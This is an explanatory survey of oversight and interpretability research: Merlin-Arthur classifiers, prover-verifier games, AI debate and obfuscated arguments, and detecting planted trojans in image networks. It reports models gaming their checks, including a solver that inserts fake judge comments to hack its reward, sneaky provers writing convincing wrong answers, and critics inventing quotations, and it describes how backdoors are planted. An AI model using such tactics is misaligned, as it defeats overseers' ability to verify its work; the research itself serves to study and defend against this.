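High accuracy doesn't prove that the selected words are evidence, because training rewards both networks for the same result and they can reach it with a code. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both classes, so neither indicates the class. But the selector sees the whole picture, so it can send a patch of sea whenever there is a boat and a patch of sky whenever there is an island. The classifier will then learn to answer "boat" for sea and "island" for sky. Anyone looking at the selections would wrongly conclude that sea distinguishes boats from islands.

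Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) had described the same problem for text in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, where a selector could send the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. They also found suspicious selections in practice. One review called a beer cloudy and "pretty gross", with "no head, no lacing", but a cooperating pair of networks selected only ". looks", "no" and "no" from it.

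To fix this, they added a third network that tries to predict the label from the words left out. The selector loses reward if this network does nearly as well as the classifier, so it can't send a full stop and leave the informative words behind. With the third network added, the selector chose "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing" from the same review.

A code can survive even this. Wäldchen and colleagues constructed a counterexample from four film reviews, in which the word "the" secretly stands for "not". A version of it looks like this:

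| Review | Class | Words sent | Words left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film is good | Positive | good | The film is |
| The film is not bad | Positive | The, bad | film is not |
| The film is bad | Negative | bad | The film is |
| The film is not good | Negative | The, good | film is not |

The classifier gets all four reviews right. The third network can only guess, because each set of leftover words belongs to one positive and one negative review. Yet "good" occurs in one review of each class, and so does the pair "the" and "bad". Wäldchen and colleagues did not think such a case very likely in real applications, but its possibility rules out a simple guarantee.

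### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Another way to break the code is to add a second selector to mislead the classifier. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a game of this kind, and Wäldchen and colleagues developed it into the Merlin-Arthur classifier. Merlin selects part of the input to make Arthur, the classifier, give the right class, while Morgana selects part of the same input to make Arthur give a wrong one. Arthur has no information about which of them made the selection, and it may answer "don't know".

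The boat-and-island code then collapses in four steps:

1. Arthur has learned to answer "boat" for sea and "island" for sky. Morgana exploits this by sending the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur answers "island".
2. Training penalises Arthur for wrong answers, so it starts to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky.
3. Arthur can't tell Merlin's selections from Morgana's, so it also answers "don't know" when Merlin sends sea or sky. The code no longer earns Merlin anything.
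4. Merlin switches to parts that Morgana cannot find in pictures of the other class, such as the boat itself.

The names come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026), which tests AI agents as provers, gives a classic example. A verifier wants to know whether two diagrams of dots and lines are different or are the same diagram with different labels. It secretly picks one, shuffles the labels and asks the prover which one it started from. A powerful prover can always tell if the diagrams differ, but if they are the same it can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

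A proof system is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of true claims, and sound if no prover can convince it of false ones. For Arthur, both become percentages that anyone can measure on test images:

completeness = share of images for which Arthur gives the right class from Merlin's selection
soundness = share of images for which Morgana fails to make Arthur give a wrong class

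An Arthur that always answered "don't know" would be perfectly sound and useless, so both numbers matter.

### What the guarantee covers

Say that Arthur fails on an image if Merlin's selection does not lead it to the right class, or if Morgana's leads it to the wrong one. For a fixed Merlin, let

ε = min over Arthur of (max over Morgana of P(Arthur fails))

This is the failure rate of the best possible Arthur against the best possible Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that there is then a set D′, containing at least a share 1 − ε of all the images, within which Merlin's selections determine the class completely. If M(y) is the part that Merlin selects from image y, then for images x and y in D′,

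P(x and y have the same class, given that x contains M(y)) = 1

To prove this, let D′ be the set of images on which the best Arthur does not fail. Suppose Merlin's selection from a boat picture in D′ also occurred in an island picture in D′. Arthur answers "boat" to that selection, so Morgana could send it from the island picture and get a wrong answer. Arthur would then fail on the island picture, so it could not be in D′.

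The guarantee applies to D′, not to the whole collection, and a set of 14 images shows why this matters. The first class has six images with a different fish in each, and one image with six fruits. The second has six images with one of those fruits in each, and one image with all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, whenever the image has one, and Arthur answers accordingly. This fails only on the two images with six objects, so ε is 2/14, or 1/7. Without those two images, a fish always means the first class. But in the full set, each fish appears in exactly one image of each class, so a particular fish gives no information about the class. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, the failure rate would be only 1%, but every fish or fruit Merlin sent would still be uninformative.

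Wäldchen and colleagues therefore proved a second result, which covers the whole collection and does not need perfect players. It concerns precision, the average chance that an image containing Merlin's selection has the same class as the image the selection came from. If the classes are equally common, then

precision ≥ 1 − c − k × s ÷ (1 − c + k × s)

where c is the shortfall in completeness and s the shortfall in soundness, each for the worse of the two classes. The factor k is larger when features are crowded into a few images of one class and spread over many of the other, as the fish are. It is also larger when Morgana is worse than Merlin at finding the features that persuade Arthur. If c and s are both 5%, precision is at least 90% when k is 1, but the guarantee drops to 71% when k is 6. No one can yet confirm that k is small for a realistic dataset. The researchers assumed that it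 usually is.

### Digits and census records

They checked that assumption on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, because small fragments recur there and precision can be measured directly. In tests with pairs of digits, one fragment that Merlin selected from a 4 occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s, and one from a 2 occurred in 16 images, all of them 2s. Measured precision was always above the guaranteed minimum. It was close to that minimum for large selections, but the guarantee was much weaker for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two digits.

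In a test with five digits, Arthur made few errors without Morgana, even when the selections were too small to reveal much about the digit, so he and Merlin must have been using a code. Adding Morgana reduced a measure of this cheating to zero. Errors then rose as the selections shrank, because Arthur's accuracy now depended on how much evidence the selected pixels contained.

Wäldchen and colleagues also tried to make Merlin hide a bias. Using census records, they trained Arthur to accept only men, as a discriminating employer might. Merlin could send one entry from each record and was penalised for sending "sex". When the researchers trained the networks without regard to soundness, Merlin sent "education" for men and "working hours" for women, a code like sea and sky. When they required at least 90% soundness, a moderate penalty no longer stopped Merlin from sending "sex". A heavy penalty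 did, but accuracy then fell to 45%, about the level of guessing. Attribution methods were easier to deceive. The researchers trained ordinary networks to give "sex" a low attribution score. The networks still identified sex about 98% of the time, but six common attribution methods no longer highlighted that entry strongly.

The adversary blocks codes that the selector invents, but not shortcuts that already exist in the data. When the census records included "relationship", which is closely linked to sex, Merlin mostly sent that, and Arthur was right 71% of the time. Similarly, a Merlin trained on the horse pictures from the Clever Hans study could send the source tag, because the tag did indicate a horse in that collection. A person would see the tag in the selection, but not what Arthur computes from it.

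Single pixels are also awkward evidence for large photographs. In *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), Merlin and Morgana instead select from a list of concepts detected in the image. This makes the evidence easier to read, but only as reliable as the program that detects the concepts.

### From selected pixels to written solutions

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let the prover send any message, not just a piece of the input. Training rewards the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. It rewards the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if the correct answer is "no", so a single prover fills the roles of both Merlin and Morgana.

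The result depends on which network commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, its best choice is to send messages that reveal nothing, because the verifier would use any information to answer "no" when that is correct. Anil and colleagues called this "flood-the-zone". If the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the verifier's method is complete and sound. If both commit at once, such a method is stable, but so is one that ignores the prover.

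In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a grid of 100 red and blue squares contained a plus sign of a certain colour, but could see only part of the grid. The prover learned to send the position of the plus. When there was none, it sent the position of the most similar patch, which the verifier rejected. The researchers then froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages directly to fool it. The verifier still rejected at least 99% of false claims, while a verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover accepted them all.

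In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to school mathematics problems. Their prover was a large language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth as much compute. In each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from all earlier rounds to score correct solutions above wrong ones. They then trained the prover, instructing it each time to be either "helpful" and solve the problem or "sneaky" and write a convincing wrong solution.

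The reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution is above the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem:

| Solution | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, above-average score | + the difference | − the difference |
| Wrong, above-average score | − the difference | + the difference |
| Average score or below | −1 | −1 |

If three solutions score 5, 3 and 1, the average is 3. The first earns 2 if it suits the prover's role and −2 if it does not. The other two earn −1 either way.

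A simpler rule worked less well. It set the reward to the verifier's score for any solution that suited the role and to a fixed penalty for any other. The helpful and sneaky solutions differed so much in style that a tiny classifier could tell them apart throughout training. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the verifier was learning to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. Under the rule in the table, the classifier was little better than chance by the last round.

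The sneaky solutions also became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The correct answer, the father's age, is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In the third, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75, so the arithmetic was right and the mistake was in reading the problem.

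Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions turned into repetitive filler. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round.

### Does it help people?

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. A prover trained only to get the right answer wrote solutions that grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised solutions. When the researchers trained with the prover-verifier game instead, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and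 more accurately as the rounds went on, and by the end they did as well as on the original model's solutions.

The game made solutions more readable, but it improved accuracy only half as much as training for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the model solved 60% of problems with the game and 80% with training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax".

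People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions over the rounds, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. The study covers one set of fairly easy problems, and the training needs problems with known answers. A small verifier may be a poorer substitute for a person when the work is harder or the reader has more time.

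*Trust but Verify* (2026) tested a back-and-forth between two language models without training either one. In theory, more rounds make the exchange safer. If a false claim survives each round with probability at most q, it survives T rounds with probability at most qᵀ, or about 3% for five rounds when q is 0.5. But a verifier that lacks the relevant knowledge may miss the same flaw every time. The method did well on difficult chemistry and physics questions, where the verifier had enough knowledge to keep challenging the prover. A verifier near the limit of its competence may reject sound arguments or accept flawed ones. The paper therefore measured how well the verdicts separated reliable answers from unreliable ones and did not claim a formal guarantee.

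### A proof is not a record of the reasoning

Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability. An explanation describes how the model reasoned, right or wrong, while a legible solution lets someone check whether the answer is correct, however the model found it. A model can provide either without the other. A mathematician may find a theorem by drawing pictures and trying examples, then publish a proof that mentions neither. Kirchner and colleagues argue that in high-stakes settings, correctness matters more than understanding.

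They also suggested that the legibility tax might arise because the prover had to solve the problem and justify its answer in the same text. A second model could instead turn the working into a readable proof. They thought this might also be safer, because pressure to make its working look good could encourage a model to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee trained a solver only for correct answers, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them. A sneaky translator, which received the correct answer so that it could avoid it, wrote convincing solutions with wrong answers. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, the translator 56.9%, and a prover trained in the ordinary game 22.3%. That comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof. The translator's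 solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more easily.

They call the translator "faithful" because its final answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time. This requirement is much weaker than Jacovi and Goldberg's, which concerns the process that produced the answer. If the solver reached 45 by a lucky guess and the translator supplied a correct derivation, the translator would still count as faithful.

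## Does a debate between AI systems expose their reasoning?

In a prover-verifier game, the verifier has to check a whole solution by itself. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game for answers that are too difficult to check this way. Two AI systems see a question and each gives an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In training, a system would debate copies of itself and learn from the judge's decisions. Afterwards, it could answer questions without a debate.

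The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The researchers illustrated this with a game about a photograph that only the debaters can see. Each debater may reveal one pixel. The honest debater says that the photograph shows a cat and points to its green eye. The other, who has to argue that it shows a dog, says that the green spot is a blade of grass. But a blade of grass would continue above or below the spot, so the liar needs a second lie about the neighbouring pixels. Eventually the two disagree about a single pixel, and the honest debater reveals it. People who played the game informally found it extremely difficult to lie successfully against someone who knew how to play.

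### Settling a long argument with a short debate

Suppose a judge who can add and can check whether a single number is prime wants to know how many primes are below 16. The correct answer is 6, but a debater claims 7. The rules require the debater to say how many primes are in each half of the range. The opponent points to a half where the count is wrong, and the debater then has to split that half in the same way.

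| Range in dispute | Primes claimed | Claimed split | True split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

After four splits, the debater is claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is not. Thirty splits would be enough for a range of about a billion numbers, because the debate follows only one line of argument.

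Irving and colleagues proved a general version. A judge who can only check finished solutions is limited to problems whose answers have short proofs (a class called NP). If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the researchers called the result an analogy for debates with human judges.

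The researchers who proposed debate also took encouragement from Go programs that had become superhuman by playing against themselves. KataGo learned the same way, yet it fell into traps that a person with a few months' practice might have avoided. A debater trained against copies of itself could likewise miss an error because its opponent misses it too.

### Debating over six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. Their judge was a small network trained to recognise a digit from a few inked pixels chosen at random. Given six such pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players saw the whole digit. One argued for the correct label and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing inked pixels until the judge had seen six. The players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the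 judge.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels (%) | Debate, liar may change the lie (%) | Debate, liar commits in advance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

If the liar does not have to commit to one wrong digit, it wins whenever the judge prefers any of the nine. It can see which pixels the honest player reveals and then steer the judge towards whichever wrong digit still looks plausible, so the honest player's three pixels have to rule out all nine. If the liar must commit to claiming that a 7 is a 1, the honest player can concentrate on the bar at the top of the 7, where a 1 has no ink.

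The researchers played nine games for each image, one for every wrong label, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the lies succeeded. The liar therefore could not lose an image by committing to a bad lie. The honest player still won far more often, because it could choose different pixels to answer each lie.

The successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was especially easy. Most of the strokes in a 5 would also fit an 8, so the best reply would be to show an empty spot where an 8 has ink. The rules prevented this because players could reveal only inked pixels. A debate in words could fail for a similar reason if the best evidence against a claim is that something is missing and the debater cannot show it.

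The experiment compared debate with random pixels, not with a single player choosing pixels to support its own answer, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having an opponent. The players also could not lie about the pixels, whereas a debater can make a false statement at any point in an argument.

### Errors that neither side can find

In the prime-counting game, the opponent has to know which half of the range contains the error. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater can often prevent the opponent from locating the error. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a trick. To deal with ambiguous statements, for example, they proposed saving a copy of an AI debater when it made a statement, so that the opponent could later ask the copy what the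 statement meant. The copy would not know how the debate had continued. They found no rule that dealt with what they called obfuscated arguments.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number too large to factor with known methods. A quick test shows that it is not prime but does not give its factors. A liar who says that it is prime can offer two subclaims, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. Both debaters know that at least one subclaim is false, but neither can tell which without factoring the number. If the debate moves on to one of them, the liar splits it again in the same way.

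Barnes and Christiano did not expect the example to defeat a real debate, because an honest debater might explain to the judge why this argument deserves no trust. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. To build one, the liar picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The liar argues for this subclaim and repeats the process. After ten rounds, a wrong answer typically rests on about five false subclaims, and the liar doesn't know which ones are false.

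Random checks are little help. If one step in a thousand is wrong, checking 20 steps at random finds it 2% of the time. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. In the physics debates, two honest arguments had each reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. Where a judge had to decide, the largest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

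Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, made the side that writes the argument responsible for finding errors. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too low or too high. They continue in this way until they reach a subclaim that a person can judge. In the last round, the prover earns

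reward = direction × (truth − estimate)

Direction is 1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high", and truth is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if false. Suppose one of an argument's ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one at random and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average reward is zero. The liar can no longer win by hiding an error that it cannot find itself.

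This puts some honest provers at a disadvantage. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be right, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could still be certain to be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, at every step, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. When all ten subclaims are necessary, ρ is 10. If the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

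An honest prover with a stable argument is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument. At a depth of 3, that is about 0.004 when ρ is 4 and 0.0001 when ρ is 10. If no stable argument exists, the game may reject a correct answer. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover. The proven limit on this extra power grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim per round, so each round can have only a few subclaims. In July 2026 the researchers corrected the definition of stability because the original had led to an error in their main theorem.

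Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a small language model with 1 billion parameters to play this game on reading-comprehension questions. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play instead of learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou concluded that models may not learn an honest strategy in training even when it is the best one in theory, and argued that scale alone did not explain the failure. But even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about how a much more capable model would play.

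### From hidden stories to visible answers

The early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual test, in which the judge must answer a question about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words without reading it. The debaters have read the story and can support their claims with verified quotations. The test compares debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

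*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) traces how the results changed. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could see the story and the judge could not. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker ones judge, and that more persuasive debaters helped more. But the same year, Kenton and colleagues tested debates without hidden information and found that judges did not consistently do better with them than when answering alone.

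Quoting the right sentence from a hidden story gives the judge a fact, which is easier than helping the judge follow a difficult argument. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore let the judge see everything. One copy of a model solved a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle and defended its solution. A second copy, the critic, chose whether to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison, the solver defended its solution without a critic. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

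| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, a critic might give an input on which a program fails, and the judge could work through that input. These judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objection without checking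 it.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, which is much simpler than the long chain of claims and replies in the original proposal. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. After adding mathematics problems, they wrote in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) that debate helps when the judge's ability is above a certain threshold.

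### People and models as judges

Irving and colleagues had worried that people might keep their existing beliefs no matter which side argued better. Carro and colleagues tested this with 507 people and ten scientific and technical subjects that few of them knew well, such as supersonic aircraft. They chose participants so that about half began with a correct general belief about the subject and half with a false one. Each person picked one of two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

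Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, still only 7.6 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy made no significant difference, with accuracy at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Combining group members' answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The results for AI judges were mixed. When the researchers gave the models no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. These models started with far more knowledge than the human participants, so there was less for a debate to correct. Letting several AI judges discuss the case did not reliably help either. In groups of similar judges, outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

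### Training models to win

The original proposal was about training models to debate, but only Guan and Hou's experiment has done so among those so far. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training debaters against themselves made their judges more accurate, which earlier attempts had failed to show. Training also gives a model many chances to learn what fools the judge.

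In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured how far this happens. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on difficult mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The judge never saw the correct answers, but the researchers could use them to measure its mistakes.

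When the solver trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and it began to repeat the solver's steps instead of checking them.

The researchers then added a critic, trained from the same model, that received whatever share of the votes the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy did not collapse. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Kenton and colleagues consider the small gain in peak accuracy less important than the fact that accuracy stayed high, because nobody can tell when to stop training if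 the correct answers are unknown.

This worked only when the critiques were short. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because their length swayed the judge. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training normally leads the players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

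Even with limits, the critic did not become honest. It was told to confirm correct solutions but was rewarded more when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented quotations from the solver. Letting the solver reply helped the weakened judge and restored the solver's accuracy almost to the level it had reached with the stronger judge. Rebuttals can therefore help in training, even though Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit from them with models that were already trained.

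Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a Qwen model and easier mathematics problems. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver also became more accurate in this experiment, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. They note that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems before training, so its designers had restricted how much it could reason. The two experiments suggest that debate can improve a solver's answers while teaching the critic to deceive.

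### The reasoning that stays out of the debate

In the Gemini experiment, each player wrote out its reasoning in private and then produced a separate statement for the judge, so the judge never saw the reasoning itself. The judge also ruled only on whether the final answer was correct, so a solver could win with the right answer and a faulty derivation.

A critic can also have information that the debate does not reliably convey to the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth.

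Some debaters argue for assigned positions rather than their own conclusions. Carro and colleagues had one copy of Claude defend a true statement and another defend a false one. They told both to stick to their line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards the same position. A reader can learn from the false side's arguments what the model can say for a claim, but nothing about why it would accept or reject that claim if it could choose.

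An honest argument may also differ from the reasoning that led to its conclusion. Barnes and Christiano note that an expert may trust a conclusion because of an intuition built from many cases, while a lay judge needs an argument in simple steps. A network that has learned to recognise a disease from thousands of scans might defend its diagnosis by listing textbook signs that it never used. If the signs are present, the opponent has nothing to refute. The argument would be sound, but it would not be a faithful explanation in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

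When a critic finds a false step in an argument, the judge has a good reason to reject the argument and can do so without knowing anything about the network. But if the critic doesn't refute the argument, the judge learns only that this critic found no flaw it could explain.

Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater read the other's activations from earlier in the debate. They expected this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. The opponent would still have to persuade a judge who cannot read activations. Reading activations would also not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. It might reveal that a debater is lying about its conclusion, but not where the error is if the debater cannot locate it either.

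## Can these tools find a fault that someone has planted?

Nobody knows the correct explanation of how an ordinary trained network works, so a tool can produce convincing but wrong explanations without anyone finding out. To avoid this problem, researchers can plant a fault and test whether the tool helps people find it. One common kind of planted fault is the trojan, or backdoor, which makes a network give a particular wrong output whenever the input contains a certain trigger. Ordinary test inputs do not contain the trigger, so they do not reveal the fault.

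Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 that classified ImageNet photographs, four of each type:

| Trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted onto any photograph gives "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style | Any photograph redrawn in the style of elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
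| Natural object | Any photograph that contains a fork gives "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

To plant the fork trojan, the researchers found photographs that already contained forks and changed their labels to "cicada". About one training image in 1,500 was enough. The network's accuracy on normal photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

They first tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a patch trigger, measuring how well each method's map matched the patch's position. Most of the methods did not clearly beat a simple edge detector. The task would be even harder in practice, because someone looking for an unknown trigger has no images that contain it.

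Feature-synthesis tools make their own images, so they do not need examples of the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two new ones. Some were forms of feature visualisation, while others built adversarial patches, adjusting a patch until pasting it into many different photographs made the network give the target class. The most successful of the existing tools adjusted an image generator instead of the pixels, which made the patches look more like real things. One of the new tools, SNAFUE, searched for natural images that produced activations similar to those from these patches.

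For each trojan, participants picked the trigger from eight options after seeing images made by the tools. Of the 1,000 participants, 900 saw ten images from a single tool, with 100 people assigned to each, and the other 100 saw the images from all nine. Guessing would give a score of 12.5%, and the best method reached 49%. Feature visualisation with the wave-based method of Olah and colleagues showed no convincing sign of success. Drawing the ten inner units that most affected the target class worked less well than drawing the unit for the class itself. No tool generally succeeded in revealing the style triggers.

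The test was also easier than a real search because the researchers gave the tools the class that the trigger produced and gave people a short list of answers. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find.

### Four secret triggers

A competition followed, which Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe. One entry beat the 49% record. Entrants could also try to name four secret triggers in the same network, this time without a list of options:

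| Entry | Spoon (gives "lawn mower") | Carrot (gives "drum") | Chair (gives "coho salmon") | Potted plant (gives "punching bag") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

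Some of the wrong answers are reasonable. A network trained on photographs could well associate boxing gloves with punching bags, so a tool that finds this link may describe the network correctly but miss the planted fault.

The two entries that found all four triggers could filter out such links because both compared the tampered network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for example, turns a word into a direction in the network's activations and uses gradients to measure how strongly that direction affects a class. It then looks for words that affect the tampered network but not the clean one. Someone checking a newly trained network may have no clean version to compare it with.

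In other competitions, entrants have only had to determine whether a network contains a trojan. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) lists 27 tasks that NIST, the American standards institute, set between 2020 and 2024, and the earliest were mainly of this kind. A program can detect a trojan without revealing what the trigger is.

### Noticing a false cue without a warning

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues like those in the horse and COVID-19 studies. In one collection of hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to every image of a child who had not reached puberty. Their other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the cue to images from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to the cue's class.

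They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible false cues and did not warn the other. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning |
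|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations were less enthusiastic about the faulty network, but no explanation led them to reject it. With a warning, only the concept scores led people to reject it. These scores measure how strongly a class depends on a concept the user names, such as "stripes", so the user has to suspect the right concept first.

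Attribution maps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map of the hand X-rays with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a scale where 1 means identical. Maps from guided backpropagation scored 0.81 for a network that relied on the tag and still scored 0.61 for one that ignored it.

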